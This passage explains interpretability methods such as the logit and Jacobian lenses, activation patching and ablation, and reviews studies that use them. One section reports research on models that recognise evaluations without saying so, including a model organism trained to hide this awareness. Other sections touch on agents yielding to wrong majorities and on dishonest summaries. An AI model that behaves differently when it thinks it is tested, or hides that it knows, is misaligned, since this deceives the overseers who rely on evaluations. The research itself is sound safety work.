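Tokenisation could explain some of this. Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into pieces that mean nothing on their own, so a state that represents the sound "ka" may have no readable token except the Latin one. The Llama 2 example weakens this explanation, because Llama 2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters and the Latin fragments still came first. Latin fragments are also far more common in training text, so the readout may favour them when a state represents only a sound.

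Besides reading the activations, Gurgurov and colleagues used them to change the script of the output. They averaged the activations for Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts, did the same for those sentences in Latin letters, and added the difference between the averages to every layer while the model answered new prompts. This largely preserved the meaning. Switching out of Latin script worked almost every time at low strengths, while switching into it was less reliable.

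They then copied the activations of individual attention heads from one run to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying five heads from a Hindi run in Devanagari into a run in Latin letters changed the output to Devanagari in 36 per cent of cases when they copied only for the first token, and in all cases when they copied throughout the reply. Copying five randomly chosen heads had no such effect. In the opposite direction, the influence was weak and spread over many heads.

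These interventions are good evidence about how the model selects a script, but they do not test whether it needs the Latin fragments to transliterate. Testing that would require removing the fragments from the middle layers and checking whether the Devanagari output got worse. The claim that Latin script is a working intermediate step therefore still rests on the readout.

### Letter counts that do not reach the output

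Datta and colleagues claim that models often compute the correct number of letters in a word and then suppress it. They tested 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while the base Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

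The activations contained more information than these answers suggest. A linear probe on the state at the end of the word recovered the count with more than 80 per cent accuracy at most layers, including for words that the model then miscounted. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy dropped below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. Some of the information had therefore been lost by that point, but much of it remained.

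Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers from each of two models. The probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct count rose in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention block added about 9 percentage points to this difference and the final MLP added another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the increase.

This is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. Suppose that at some layer the wrong answer "1" has a probability of 2 per cent and the correct answer "2" has 1 per cent. If both logits then rise by the same amount relative to all other tokens, the probabilities might reach 60 and 30 per cent. The gap grows from 1 to 30 percentage points, but the logit difference stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and nothing has suppressed the correct answer. The gap also had to end up positive, because the researchers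 included only prompts that the model got wrong. Plotting the logit difference for the same prompts would show whether the correct answer was ever more probable than the wrong one.

The study's interventions provide only limited evidence. The researchers copied activations from an original prompt into a run with an altered word or letter and measured how much of the preference for the original count returned. No attention head restored it strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the activations of one late head weakened the preference by 10 to 15 per cent, as a suppressing component would.

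The probes establish that the states contain information about the count, but a probe may do part of the counting itself. The models may never turn that information into an answer, and the last layers may output a default such as "1" instead. This would explain the errors without any suppression. The larger and instruction-tuned models gave similar results, so comparing models within this size range does not determine which explanation is correct.

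### Agents that yield to a majority

In Ni and Zou's study, a language model takes part in a written discussion with several scripted agents. The model completes a sentence such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is" with "Madrid", and the scripted agents then say "Rome". If the model changes its answer to "Rome", the output alone isn't enough to tell whether any of its original reasoning remains. Ni and Zou therefore looked inside the model for "Spain", which it needs for the correct answer but which appears nowhere in the discussion.

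They read the state just before the agent's second answer and checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100 tokens. They then subtracted the rate for an unrelated country from the rate for "Spain", so a score of 0 means "Spain" appeared no more often than chance and 1 means it always appeared. The table gives the results for agents that yielded to three others. The last two columns are for runs in which the researchers hid the agent's first answer from it.

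| Model | Yielded | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Yielded, first answer hidden | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

The original premise was still readable in many agents that gave the majority's answer. It was also readable in all four models when the first answer, "Madrid", was hidden, which rules out one simple explanation, that the model merely worked backwards from that word in its context.

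Ni and Zou registered their hypotheses and the layers they would read before collecting the test data, which makes their comparison between lenses more credible than most. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, however, they had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better on separate development questions. The Jacobian lens still did better on Gemma, which is the fairest case because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted no difference between the two.

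The Jacobian lens's advantage depends partly on the cut-off of 100 tokens. When the researchers compared ranks directly, the logit lens also placed the premise above the unrelated entity. Its margin was about the same as the Jacobian lens's in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly larger in Gemma. With a cut-off of ten tokens, the Jacobian lens's score fell to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other three models, so an investigator who saved only the top ten tokens at each layer would have missed nearly everything in the table.

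A control on the development questions suggests that whether "Spain" appears in the lens readout depends on what the agent does with the text, not only on the mention of the Sagrada Familia. When a coordinator ordered the agent to give a particular wrong answer regardless of what it believed, the score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models, although the text still named the building. A score near zero doesn't show that a model lacks the correct answer, however, since these models had known it a moment before.

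Ni and Zou also added the direction for the original premise to the states of agents that had yielded. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely next token in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for an unrelated premise. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19 and 9 per cent, and their margins of error touch. They chose the best strength for the added direction after seeing the results, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high. In Gemma and Llama, adding the premise direction had no useful effect, although adding the direction for the answer itself worked in every model. The premise was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B, but there is no sign that it could still influence Gemma's answer.

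Two further attempts failed. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers tried to read the agent's preferred multiple-choice letter while it stated a different one as instructed. At the layer they had chosen in advance, the readout ranked the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases. They also let three copies of each model debate freely and used the lens to collect a hidden vote from each copy. In the first round, the majority hidden vote was no more accurate than the majority stated answer for any model.

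### Reading the kind of uncertainty

Braun and colleagues tried to use the Jacobian lens to separate the kinds of doubt in a model, which entropy alone does not distinguish. They sorted lists of words that express doubt or certainty into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they used the lens in reverse to find the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write it. They then subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get one direction per category.

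To score a whole reply, they measure how well the state at the end of the model's written reasoning lines up with these four directions. They multiply this by the mean entropy of the reasoning tokens:

score = alignment at the end of reasoning × mean entropy

Braun and colleagues tested whether higher scores indicate wrong answers. They used three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They reported the area under the ROC curve, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

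| Score | All replies | Replies of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | 68.6% | 52.4% |
| Mean entropy | 67.3% | 65.8% |
| Alignment × entropy | 71.1% | 69.3% |

Models write longer replies when they are wrong, so length alone predicts errors nearly as well as many elaborate methods, except when the replies compared are of similar length. The combined score keeps most of its accuracy even then. It beats entropy by about 3.5 points, a modest gain that held for all three models. The lens part alone clearly beat entropy only on Magistral, and it did worse than entropy on Qwen3.5.

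An investigator would probably find the labels more interesting than the score, because they seem to explain why the model is uncertain, but the evidence for them is weaker. In a preliminary test, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that created each kind of uncertainty without naming it, and the lens turned the differences into fitting words, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity and "controversial" for conflicting evidence. But when the method labels a single token, it divides 100 per cent between the four categories even if there is no uncertainty. In a reply about Hamlet and Ophelia, it labels the final "her" as general uncertainty, although it is hard to see what is uncertain about that word.

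Adding one of the four directions to the model's states made it hesitate even on simple questions. The directions therefore affect how much doubt the model expresses, but this does not establish that a reading of "ambiguity" identifies what caused the doubt in an ordinary reply. The directions come from words of doubt, so the score may largely reflect how much the model has hedged in its reasoning. A count of words such as "maybe" and "unclear" would be a useful comparison, but the main results do not include one.

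### Predicting errors from the layers

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLM Microscope* whether a model's layers contain information about correctness that its output lacks. They tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and on MMLU. They used the logit lens to measure the entropy at each layer and, in several ways, how strongly that layer favoured the token the model eventually wrote. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right.

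On TriviaQA, the predictions were correct 73 to 78 per cent of the time. For Gemma 2 9B, always giving the more common verdict would be correct 73.5 per cent of the time, and the lens raises this only to 77.4 per cent. For Llama 2 13B, the lens raises it from 59.1 to 77.9 per cent. Asking the models to rate their own confidence worked about as well for Llama 3 8B but much worse for the Llama 2 models.

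In all six models, a classifier given only the earlier layers did better than one given only the last layer. This is the study's best evidence that internals add information beyond output probabilities. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the earlier layers provide many times more numbers to learn from. Also, when the classifier was given all the layers, the last layer's entropy and cross-entropy were its most useful inputs.

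The tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens in the three models where the researchers could test it. On TriviaQA, its areas under the curve were 0.782, 0.846 and 0.829, against 0.790, 0.847 and 0.835 for the logit lens. Another measure compared the lens readout before and after each MLP to estimate how much stored knowledge the MLP contributed. This measure predicted correctness fairly well on TriviaQA but was close to chance on MMLU.

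Liu and colleagues did not intervene on these signals, so the classifier may have learned which kinds of question each model tends to get wrong. Obscure topics could leave a recognisable pattern in the layers even if the model represents nothing about its own reliability. Testing the classifier on subjects absent from its training data would help to show whether it detects such a representation or only recognises the kind of question.

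### Evaluation awareness that the model does not mention

Some models recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than in ordinary use. Developers usually look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but that misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK government test that shows the problem. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, against 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

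Testing whether a lens can detect evaluation awareness that a model does not mention requires knowing when that awareness is present. The researchers therefore built a model organism, a model trained to have a particular property for study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. It produced the sign on 99.7 per cent of MMLU questions but on only 5.0 per cent of prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent, and telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate below 1 per cent on every set of prompts where they tried this.

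They then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared. For the Jacobian lens, they compared the total probability it gave to words about evaluation with the total for words about ordinary deployment. They also tested linear probes and activation oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. All three worked best just before the reasoning began. The table gives areas under the ROC curve at that point.

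| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The lens did best overall, but not well enough to rely on for an individual reply. Its figures come from the best of 22 ways of scoring the words, so they would probably be lower in a new test. The BBH result is less impressive than it looks, because the first word of the prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an area of 0.97, higher than that of any method in the table.

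The label "evaluation" may be part of the problem. The sign appeared mostly where the original Qwen model would have said that a prompt looked like a test question, and slightly less often where it would have suspected the user's intentions. The trained model may therefore respond to the format of an exam question without representing anything that the word "evaluation" would describe. A lens that looks for such words would then miss this response even if the lens worked perfectly.

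The study's interventions used a probe direction instead of the lens. Adding this direction to the activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate on MMLU from 99.7 to 90.6 per cent. As a detector, the same direction had a median area under the curve of only 0.49, so it could change the behaviour without predicting when it would occur. Ni and Zou found the reverse in Gemma, where they could read the premise but adding it had no effect.

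## Testing whether the model uses what the lens shows

In Gemma-4-E4B, Ni and Zou could read "Spain" from the model's states, but adding the direction for "Spain" did not restore the answer that depends on it. A word that the lens shows at layer 40 may be left over from layer 15 and have no further use. It may also be a by-product of representing something else. A state that represents the Eiffel Tower probably points partly towards "Paris" because the two names often occur together, even if later layers work out the city from the landmark and ignore that part of the state.

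*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer that process nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the directions that the probes relied on had almost no effect on the predictions. Blocking a single attention connection, to the most recent bracket still open, made the model fail. Both the depth and the most recent open bracket were readable, and only the interventions showed which one the predictions depended on.

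### Activation patching

Activation patching changes one activation and measures what happens to the output. It takes two prompts and three runs:

1. In the source run, the model processes a prompt that leads to a different answer, and the investigator saves the activations.
2. In the target run, the model processes the prompt under investigation without any change.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the target prompt again, but at one layer and position the investigator replaces the activation with the one from the source run. All later computation continues from the new value.

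The target run is different from the target token. In the example below, the target token is "Rome" and the foil is "Paris".

Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as the source prompt and "The Colosseum is in the city of" as the target prompt, on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each landmark takes four tokens, so " Tower" and "um" are at the same position. For the state at " Tower" after layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When the user drags the cell for that state onto "um" at the same layer, PatchLens runs the target prompt with the Eiffel Tower state substituted there, and the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

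In code, the patch takes two traces:

```python
layer, pos = 20, 5

with llama.trace(source_prompt, remote=True):
    donor = nnsight.save(llama.model.layers[layer].output[:, pos])

with llama.trace(target_prompt, remote=True):
    llama.model.layers[layer].output[:, pos] = donor
    z = llama.lm_head.output[0, -1].float()
    patched = nnsight.save(z[rome] - z[paris])
```

Positions count from 0 and include the start token. Leaving out the line that writes `donor` gives the logit difference of the target run.

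The patch replaces all 8,192 numbers in the state, so it shows that something in the state at " Tower" determines the city, but not that the part the lens decodes as "Paris" does. The same vector also identifies the landmark, and the remaining layers could retrieve the city from that. Lincroft and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the patch establishes that the output depended on the tokens a learner read in the cell. Changing the state only along the lens direction for "Paris" would test that claim more directly.

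### The normalised effect

A change of the top answer is a coarse measure, since a patch may move the model most of the way to "Paris" and leave "Rome" just ahead. The usual measure is

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

where each term is the logit difference between the same two tokens in one of the three runs. Suppose Rome minus Paris is +2.4 in the target run, −2.4 in the source run and −1.2 in the patched run. The effect is

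(−1.2 − 2.4) / (−2.4 − 2.4) = −3.6 / −4.8 = 0.75

so the patch moved the model three quarters of the way to the source's answer. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the patch fully transferred the source's preference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this measure and find that it typically lies between 0 and 1. A negative value means that the patch strengthened the original answer.

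A patch that only damages the model can also score well. If it removes the model's preference between the two cities, the logit difference is 0 and the effect is (0 − 2.4) / (−4.8) = 0.5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore advises checking the two answers separately. If the log-probability of "Rome" fell and that of "Paris" did not rise, the patch probably damaged the model instead of transferring the landmark.

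The ratio is also unstable when the two prompts hardly differ. With a gap of 0.2 between source and target, a stray shift of 0.1 gives an effect of 0.5. When combining many pairs, dividing the average shift by the average gap is safer than averaging the ratios.

### Sweeping layers and positions

A single patch tests only one site, so to find where the deciding information is, the investigator repeats the patch at every layer and position and plots the effects in a grid like the lens heatmap. The Colosseum prompt has 11 tokens including the start token, so 80 layers require 880 patched runs. The start token and "The" come before the landmark, so the causal mask makes their states the same in both runs. Patching them must have zero effect, so those 160 runs are a check on the code, and only the other 720 can show an effect.

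Two edges of the grid are known in advance. At the embeddings, the prompts differ only in the landmark's four tokens. After the last layer, the next-token prediction depends only on the state at "of", so patching that state gives 1 and patching any other gives 0. Between these two edges, attention must carry the deciding information from the landmark to "of", and the sweep shows at which layers this happens.

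The investigator can compare this grid with the lens readings. Suppose the effect at "of" reaches 0.8 by layer 35, but in the source run the lens first shows "Paris" there at layer 50. Then the information must have arrived in a form the lens could not decode. If instead the lens shows "Paris" at layer 30 and the effect there is still near zero, later layers probably ignore or overwrite what the lens decodes.

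Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole residual stream before patching smaller parts, such as the output of one MLP or attention head. The most fine-grained version, path patching, sends the replaced activation to only one chosen later component. It can distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) compared a sweep across layers with what probes could read. Llama 3.3 70B played a researcher talking to a partner whose expertise it had to infer from how the partner wrote. Probes identified which of four expertise levels the partner had with an accuracy of 0.79 at layer 8, but their accuracy was near chance (0.25) by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference between the two states at one layer. They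 measured the normalised effect on a probe's confidence at the last layer, rather than on a logit difference. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and over 0.90 from layer 40. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise.

The most readable layer was almost the worst place to intervene. But the method itself produces part of the curve, because fewer layers remain to alter a patch made closer to the readout. The partner's messages also stay in the context, so layers after the eighth may have recovered the original expertise from them and overwritten the patch. Okamoto and Sarti call the study an initial demonstration. It covers one model and 28 synthetic dialogues generated by a version of the same model.

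### Controls

A large effect for one pair of prompts may have little to do with the landmark. Patching in a state from an unrelated sentence, such as one about a soup recipe, shows how much any foreign state disrupts the output. This may make "Rome" less likely, but it should not produce "Paris". Patching in a state from another landmark is a stricter test, since a state from "Big Ben" should produce "London". Patching other positions at the same layer shows whether the effect is specific to the original position.

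When an intervention adds a direction, the control is to add a random direction of the same length. Liang and colleagues used this control in their small transformers that follow chains of relations. After the model applies a relation, the state at that relation's token changes to a "consumed" state. Putting the consumed state back when the relation has to be applied makes the model skip that relation. At the 14th position, this cut accuracy to 9.4 per cent. Adding one direction, estimated from earlier positions, restored accuracy to 93.8 per cent, while a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4 per cent. The consumed state must therefore still have contained the relation, but in a form the model no longer used.

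The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in more than their city, so a single pair of prompts cannot show that an effect comes from the city alone. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts. With that many, an investigator can choose the site using half of the pairs and measure the effect on the other half. This avoids overstating the effect, because the highest of 720 effects will be high partly by chance.

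*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a ten-step check for patching experiments. The steps include recording both unpatched runs before patching, reproducing some of the results, and repeating the analysis with other measures, random seeds and types of prompt.

### What a null result can mean

If the patched run still outputs "Rome", the investigator may have chosen the wrong site. A patch at "um" may come after attention has already copied the landmark's identity to later tokens. A patch at "of" may come before the information has arrived, in which case later layers will still retrieve the Colosseum's city.

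The model may also have more than one path to the answer. In some cases, disrupting an attention head causes a backup head to partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so a head that normally adds 2 logits would appear to add only 0.6. Earlier work had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name into the output. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three.

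Badly built pairs are another common cause. The model may be unable to answer one of the prompts correctly, or the prompts may have different lengths, so that the patch puts the state for one word at the position of another. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score other models' replies, shortens the source to the target's length and copies position by position, without aligning the words. Trailing spaces can also produce misleading output, and two of the ten students who tried the first version of PatchLens lost confidence in it after this happened.

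A few larger patches help to find the cause. If the two prompts have the same length, replacing the states at all positions after one layer must give an effect of 1, because later layers receive no other input. Any other result means the code is wrong. Next, the investigator patches the landmark's four tokens together. If that works and the single patch did not, the information is spread over several tokens, or more than one of them supplies it.

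Reversing the patch can reveal parts that the first direction missed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Copying the head's output from the Nobel run into a run on random words does nothing, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Copying its output from the random words into the Nobel run breaks the answer, which shows that the head is necessary. If either of two heads is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one changes nothing.

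### Ablation and steering along a lens direction

To test the word in the readout and not the whole state, the investigator can change only the part of the state that the lens reads as that word. For the logit lens, the direction v for a token is its row of W_U. For the Jacobian lens, it is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. Steering adds some amount of this direction to the state, and ablation removes what is there:

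steering: h ← h + αv

ablation: h ← h − (v · h / v · v) v

In the toy model, the middle state was (1, 7) and the row for Paris was (0, 2). The dot product of the state with the row is 14, and that of the row with itself is 4, so ablation subtracts 14/4 = 3.5 times the row and leaves (1, 0). The investigator then runs the last layer on this state. The layer was responding to the Paris component if its update is no longer (6, −6), and was not if the update stays the same.

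*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a swap, which measures how much of each of two lens directions a state contains and exchanges the amounts:

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the two directions. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which accounts for any overlap between the directions, and σ swaps the two entries of c. The rest of the state is unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" with "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6".

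They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to the one that fits the new concept in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5. Swapping the answers directly took effect later than swapping the intermediate concepts, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer, and that the swap doesn't work only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

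The same method also revealed a readable word that the model did not use in one task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different tasks. They then swapped "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This difference could not be seen from the readout alone, because the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. The continuation may have relied on the unchanged states of the passage itself, so the result shows only that it did not need the word "Spanish" at the changed tokens.

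Ablation can test whether a trained change in behaviour depends on what the lens shows. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupts a task. They then tested it on summarising work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the lens. Ablating the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so ablation alone did not increase dishonesty on this test. On a second test, the ablation reversed only part of the improvement and also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48.

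A failed ablation is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in other directions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the directions from which probes could read parts of the solution affected performance about as little as removing random directions, while replacing whole states had much stronger effects. How well a direction matches a probe is also a poor guide to whether the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe into smaller features. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, about three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe's weights.

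### What a successful patch establishes

The Colosseum patch shows that the state at " Tower" after layer 20 is enough to produce "Paris" in this sentence. Other positions or layers may hold the same information, and another prompt about the same landmark may depend on a different position or layer. The patch also does not show what computed the information, because the state contains the results of every earlier layer at that position.

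The patched run is also an artificial mixture. The state at "um" describes the Eiffel Tower, while the tokens just before it still spell most of "Colosseum". No ordinary text produces this combination, so the model may respond through a path it would not normally use. Zeroing an activation is riskier because zero has no special meaning inside the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer patching between two similar prompts, which usually keeps the model closer to states it reaches by itself.

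Zhang and Nanda's experiments show how much this choice can matter. In GPT-2 XL, they patched groups of five neighbouring MLPs at the last token of the subject. When they created the second prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, the peak was a fifth to a half as high. In GPT-2 small, noise made one head appear to harm the task it normally helps with. They think noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, although they call their evidence tentative.

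### How newcomers read lens and patching results

Lincroft and colleagues' first workshop shows how easily a lens reading can suggest more than it supports. The thirteen philosophy students applied the logit lens to their own prompts, and nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting. One wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the layers before the last, where the top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was rightly unsure how to draw firm conclusions about general trends from this. Showing that the model first computed a gender-stereotyped answer and then replaced it would require finding the same pattern with many occupations, testing versions with the genders reversed, and ablating "steward" to see whether the answer changes. Several students asked for a way to intervene, which is why PatchLens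 offers patching as well as the lens.

The later study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a browser tool that illustrates how GPT-2 works, among 61 people with no formal background in AI. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 out of 13 on a quiz about how language models produce text, and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, although it rules out a large advantage for PatchLens.

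Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Some of this gap probably arises because Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, while PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. PatchLens users also rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. The quiz had no questions about interpreting a patch, so it did not measure how often people misread one. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that a tool should state right beside the result what a single intervention cannot establish, because users will not connect an earlier warning with the result.
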